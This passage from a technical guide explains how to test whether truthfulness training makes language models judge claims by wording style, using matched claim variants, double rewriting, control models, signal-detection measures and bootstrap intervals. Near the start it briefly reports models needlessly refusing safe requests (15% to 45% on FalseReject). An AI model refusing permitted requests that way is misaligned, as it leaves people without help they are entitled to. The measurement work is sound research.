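Tests like this become too easy as models improve. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), recent models refuse at most 2.8% of XSTest's safe requests but 15% to 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer set. A truth test made up of well-known facts would also become too easy, which is another reason to include unfamiliar claims. The same paper found that a separate filter, rather than the model, caused about three quarters of Claude Opus 5's apparent refusals on another benchmark. Testers should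 therefore count blocked prompts and missing answers separately from rejected claims.

### Writing the five versions

The table shows one true claim in each style. Its false twin has "higher" instead of "lower".

| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain | "Water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain than at sea level." |
| Hedged | "I'm not sure, but I think water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain than at sea level." |
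| Confident | "I'm completely certain that water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain than at sea level." |
| Informal | "ok so water boils at a lower temp on a high mountain than at sea level" |
| Sensational | "Shocking! Water boils at a LOWER temperature on a high mountain than at sea level!" |

Because every claim appears in every style, a difference between styles can't be due to one style having harder claims. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a smaller test of this kind, which presented falsehoods about 25 facts in five ways each. The model, Minerva-7B, made errors on 18 of the facts when the prompt presupposed the falsehood and on 3 under another framing. It erred on 16 facts only under the first framing and on one only under the second, which is strong evidence of a difference even with just 25 facts. The test included only 20 prompts with true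 premises, too few to pair each fact with a true version in every framing.

A single phrase may have effects of its own, so each style needs several templates. Du and colleagues wrote ten for each of theirs.

Two people who haven't seen the models' answers should then compare each version with the plain one and check whether one could be true while the other is false. Adding "roughly" or "might" would often fail this check, but adding "I'm not sure, but" would pass. In longer texts, the reviewers should also look for missing details, which were a problem in Lai's rewrites of entertainment news. If one version fails and nobody can fix it, the tester should drop that claim and its twin in every style.

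### Rewriting twice

A program can put "I'm not sure, but" in front of a sentence. Making an article informal or sensational usually takes a language model, which also makes changes that nobody asked for, such as correcting typos. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a way to cancel out these side effects. The language model rewrites a text in the new style and then rewrites the result back into the old style. The tester compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original:

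effect of style = average of (score of the text in the new style − score after rewriting it back)

Both rewrites have been through the language model, so they should share its side effects.

Reber and colleagues tested this on a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. A reward model gave one of these reviews −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers a review's score by two points. But when GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the whole set of reviews, this double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers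 added, while the other estimates drifted away from zero.

The correction also matters for real data. For several leading reward models, comparing long answers with short ones gave a much larger estimate of length's effect than double rewriting did.

The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, and that they change the score by the same amount whatever the style. *RewardExplainer* (2026) casts some doubt on the first assumption. A model grader gave ordinary rewrites an average of 9.4 out of 10 when they added a feature but 8.0 when they removed one. If making a text sensational adds details and making it sober again removes too few of them, the side effects won't cancel.

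Testers should use several rewriting models from different developers and report the results for each. Singh and colleagues used only one rewriting model, which is a weakness of their work.

### Training and questioning the models

Any fine-tuning can change how a model answers, so a difference before and after truthfulness training may not come from the truthfulness training itself. The test therefore needs a control model that starts from the same model and gets the same number of examples and training steps, but learns a task unrelated to truth. Laubrock's experiment on judgments of authorship included several controls of this kind. One was trained on the same news texts, but to judge whether each was about politics, business or society. Its authorship judgments on the three main test sets were about the same as those of a model trained only on ordinary conversations, so practice at answering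 yes/no questions about texts didn't explain the effect of the authorship labels.

Laubrock also trained models on deliberately misleading labels that marked the more formal half of the texts as AI-written, regardless of who wrote them. Researchers could check a crossed test in a similar way, by training one model on data that labels every hedged claim false and every plain claim true. If the test doesn't find a large style effect in that model, it isn't sensitive enough. It would also help to train a model on the real truthfulness data, balanced so that hedges are equally common among true and false claims. If the style effect disappears, the imbalance in the original data probably caused it.

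Each kind of training needs several runs, because a single run can be misleading. When Laubrock trained three models on random labels, their response criteria ranged from −1.10 to 2.33.

Models should get identical prompts before and after training. Where possible, testers should record

log-odds = log P("true") − log P("false")

which uses the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible answers. Verdicts alone may vary too little to be informative. In 23 of Laubrock's 36 main comparisons, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The order of the options also matters. One untrained model called 89% of chat messages AI-written with the options in one order and none of them with the options reversed. Laubrock asked every question in both orders and averaged the log-odds.

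Finally, the models should do a control task on the same texts, as Singh and colleagues recommended, to detect general confusion. For short claims, the task could be a question about content, such as "According to this sentence, does water boil at a higher or lower temperature on a mountain?" It should be about as hard as the truth judgments, because models could pass a very easy task despite a general loss of ability.

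### A worked example

Suppose a model accepts the following shares of claims. The numbers are invented.

| | Plain true | Plain false | Hedged true | Hedged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88% | 25% | 84% | 20% |
| After training | 90% | 20% | 70% | 6% |

With equal numbers of claims in each group, accuracy is the average of the acceptance rates for true claims and the rejection rates for false ones:

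before: (88 + 75 + 84 + 80) / 4 = 81.8%

after: (90 + 80 + 70 + 94) / 4 = 83.5%

After the training, the model rejects 30% of hedged truths, up from 16%. Its accuracy on hedged claims still stays at 82%, because it also rejects 14 percentage points more of the hedged falsehoods. Accuracy on plain claims rises from 81.5% to 85%, so the training seems to have helped a little, even when accuracy is reported separately for each style.

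The signal detection measures do show it. They use the formulas from the first section, with acceptance of a true claim as a hit.

| | z(true accepted) | z(false accepted) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, plain | 1.175 | −0.674 | 1.85 | −0.25 |
| Before, hedged | 0.994 | −0.842 | 1.84 | −0.08 |
| After, plain | 1.282 | −0.842 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| After, hedged | 0.524 | −1.555 | 2.08 | 0.52 |

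For hedged claims after training, for example, d′ is 0.524 + 1.555 = 2.08, and c is −½ × (0.524 − 1.555) = 0.52.

The training improved discrimination by about the same amount in both styles. Before training, the criterion was 0.17 higher for hedged claims than for plain ones (−0.08 − (−0.25)), and afterwards it was 0.74 higher (0.52 − (−0.22)). The gap grew by 0.56, calculated before rounding. If the control model's gap grew by 0.10, about 0.46 of the increase would be due to truthfulness training rather than fine-tuning in general.

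### How certain the result is

A model's answers to ten versions of one claim aren't independent pieces of evidence. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing model evaluations, cites a finding from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that standard errors can more than triple after accounting for repeated answers to the same item.

Testers can allow for this by resampling whole pairs of claims. They draw pairs at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original test, keeping all ten versions of each pair together. They then recalculate the growth in the criterion gap, and repeat the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval.

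The number of claims strongly affects how precise the result is. If we treat the eight acceptance rates in the example as independent, the approximate 95% interval for the growth of 0.56 runs from 0.13 to 0.99 with 100 pairs of claims, and from 0.34 to 0.78 with 400. Real intervals will often be narrower because the same claims appear in every condition, but subtracting the control model's change or splitting the claims by familiarity widens them. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using this kind of approximation with fewer than a few hundred items, so these figures are only a planning guide.

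If a model accepts every true claim in some style, z is infinite. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to each count of accepted claims and 1 to each total before calculating the rates. A test with four non-plain styles also has four chances to show a gap by luck, so testers should name the main comparison in advance.

### Reading the results

The table shows what different kinds of change could look like after training, starting from the same untrained model. Each cell in the middle columns gives the share of true claims accepted, then the share of false claims accepted.

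| Result | Plain: true, false | Hedged: true, false | d′: plain, hedged | Criterion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88%, 25% | 84%, 20% | 1.85, 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Stricter about everything | 75%, 12% | 69%, 9% | 1.85, 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Stricter about hedged claims | 90%, 20% | 70%, 6% | 2.12, 2.08 | 0.74 |
| Worse at judging hedged claims | 88%, 25% | 66%, 40% | 1.85, 0.67 | 0.17 |

A model that has become stricter about all claims hasn't learned to judge by style. The likely cause is that its training data lacked true claims for it to accept, as Raza and colleagues' data did. Developers should add about as many true claims as false ones, with acceptance as the correct response. If the model is a classifier that produces a score, they can also just lower its cut-off.

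If the model has become stricter mainly about hedged claims, developers should count how often hedges appear under each label in the training data. If the rates differ, developers can rewrite examples so that true and false claims appear in every style, as in the style-varied training that made news classifiers more robust. Röttger and colleagues similarly suggest reducing needless refusals by training on contrasting examples that use the same alarming words safely and unsafely. If hedges are equally common under both labels but people or model graders assigned the labels, the labels may be biased. Developers should then have someone check a sample of the hedged claims against evidence and correct any wrong labels.

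The source of the bias may instead be a reward model, which developers can retrain or edit. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes training a reward model on rewritten answers so that it responds to changes in substance and ignores irrelevant features. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the final step, which turns the reward model's activations into a score. It learns how features such as length and confidence affect the score, then reduces the influence of those that matter most in a given dataset. Across five reward models, it raised average accuracy on three tests of bias by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points, more than two methods that required retraining. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether models trained with the edited scores treat other people's hedged claims more fairly, so developers would need to run the crossed test again after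 such a fix.

If d′ has fallen for one style, the control task helps to find the cause. If the model also fails the control questions about content, training has probably damaged its general ability to read that style, and developers could use fewer training steps or mix in more ordinary text written in it. If the model passes them, the problem is more specific to judging truth, and the training data need more correctly labelled claims in that style, both true and false.

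### When relying on style is reasonable

A larger criterion gap could also mean that the model has learned a real connection between hedging and falsity. To check this, testers can convert the gap into odds. If the evidence for true and false claims is normally distributed with equal spread, as the d′ formula assumes, then

implied odds ratio = e^(d′ × criterion gap)

To justify the gap, the odds of truth would have to be this many times higher for plain claims than for hedged ones, if wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting one. In the worked example, the ratio rises from about 1.4 before training to 4.7 after. If hedges appeared in 30% of true claims and 60% of false ones, as in an earlier example, the right ratio would be 1.75 / 0.5 = 3.5, so the trained model gives hedges somewhat more weight than those data would justify. If hedges are equally common among true and false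 claims where people use the model, the right ratio is 1.

Testers should calculate the ratio separately for familiar and unfamiliar claims. The model in the table gives hedges exactly the weight that a ratio of 3.5 justifies.

| | Plain: true, false | Hedged: true, false | d′ (average) | Criterion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar claims | 96%, 7% | 92%, 3% | 3.3 | 0.38 |
| Unfamiliar claims | 86%, 52% | 42%, 12% | 1.0 | 1.25 |

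This model rejects most hedged unfamiliar truths but very few hedged familiar ones. If the gap for familiar claims were 0.74 instead, the implied ratio would be about 11, which would suggest that wording was overriding the model's factual knowledge.

Testers can also tell the model that hedges are equally common in true and false claims and see whether it stops relying on them. But models may handle any stated frequency badly. When Laubrock changed the stated share of AI-written texts from 20% to 80%, models without post-training changed their log-odds by 6% to 51% of the ideal amount, while five of six post-trained models changed theirs by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. To see whether a model's response to the statement about hedges is unusual, testers should also measure how it responds to a stated share of true claims.

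If the model's use of style is reasonable and hedging is connected to falsity in the same way where people will use the model, developers don't need to remove that connection from the training data. They can reduce the remaining errors by giving the model evidence on unfamiliar subjects, for example through a search tool. If the connection is different where people will use the model, developers should collect training claims from that setting or balance styles across true and false claims so that the model learns to ignore style.
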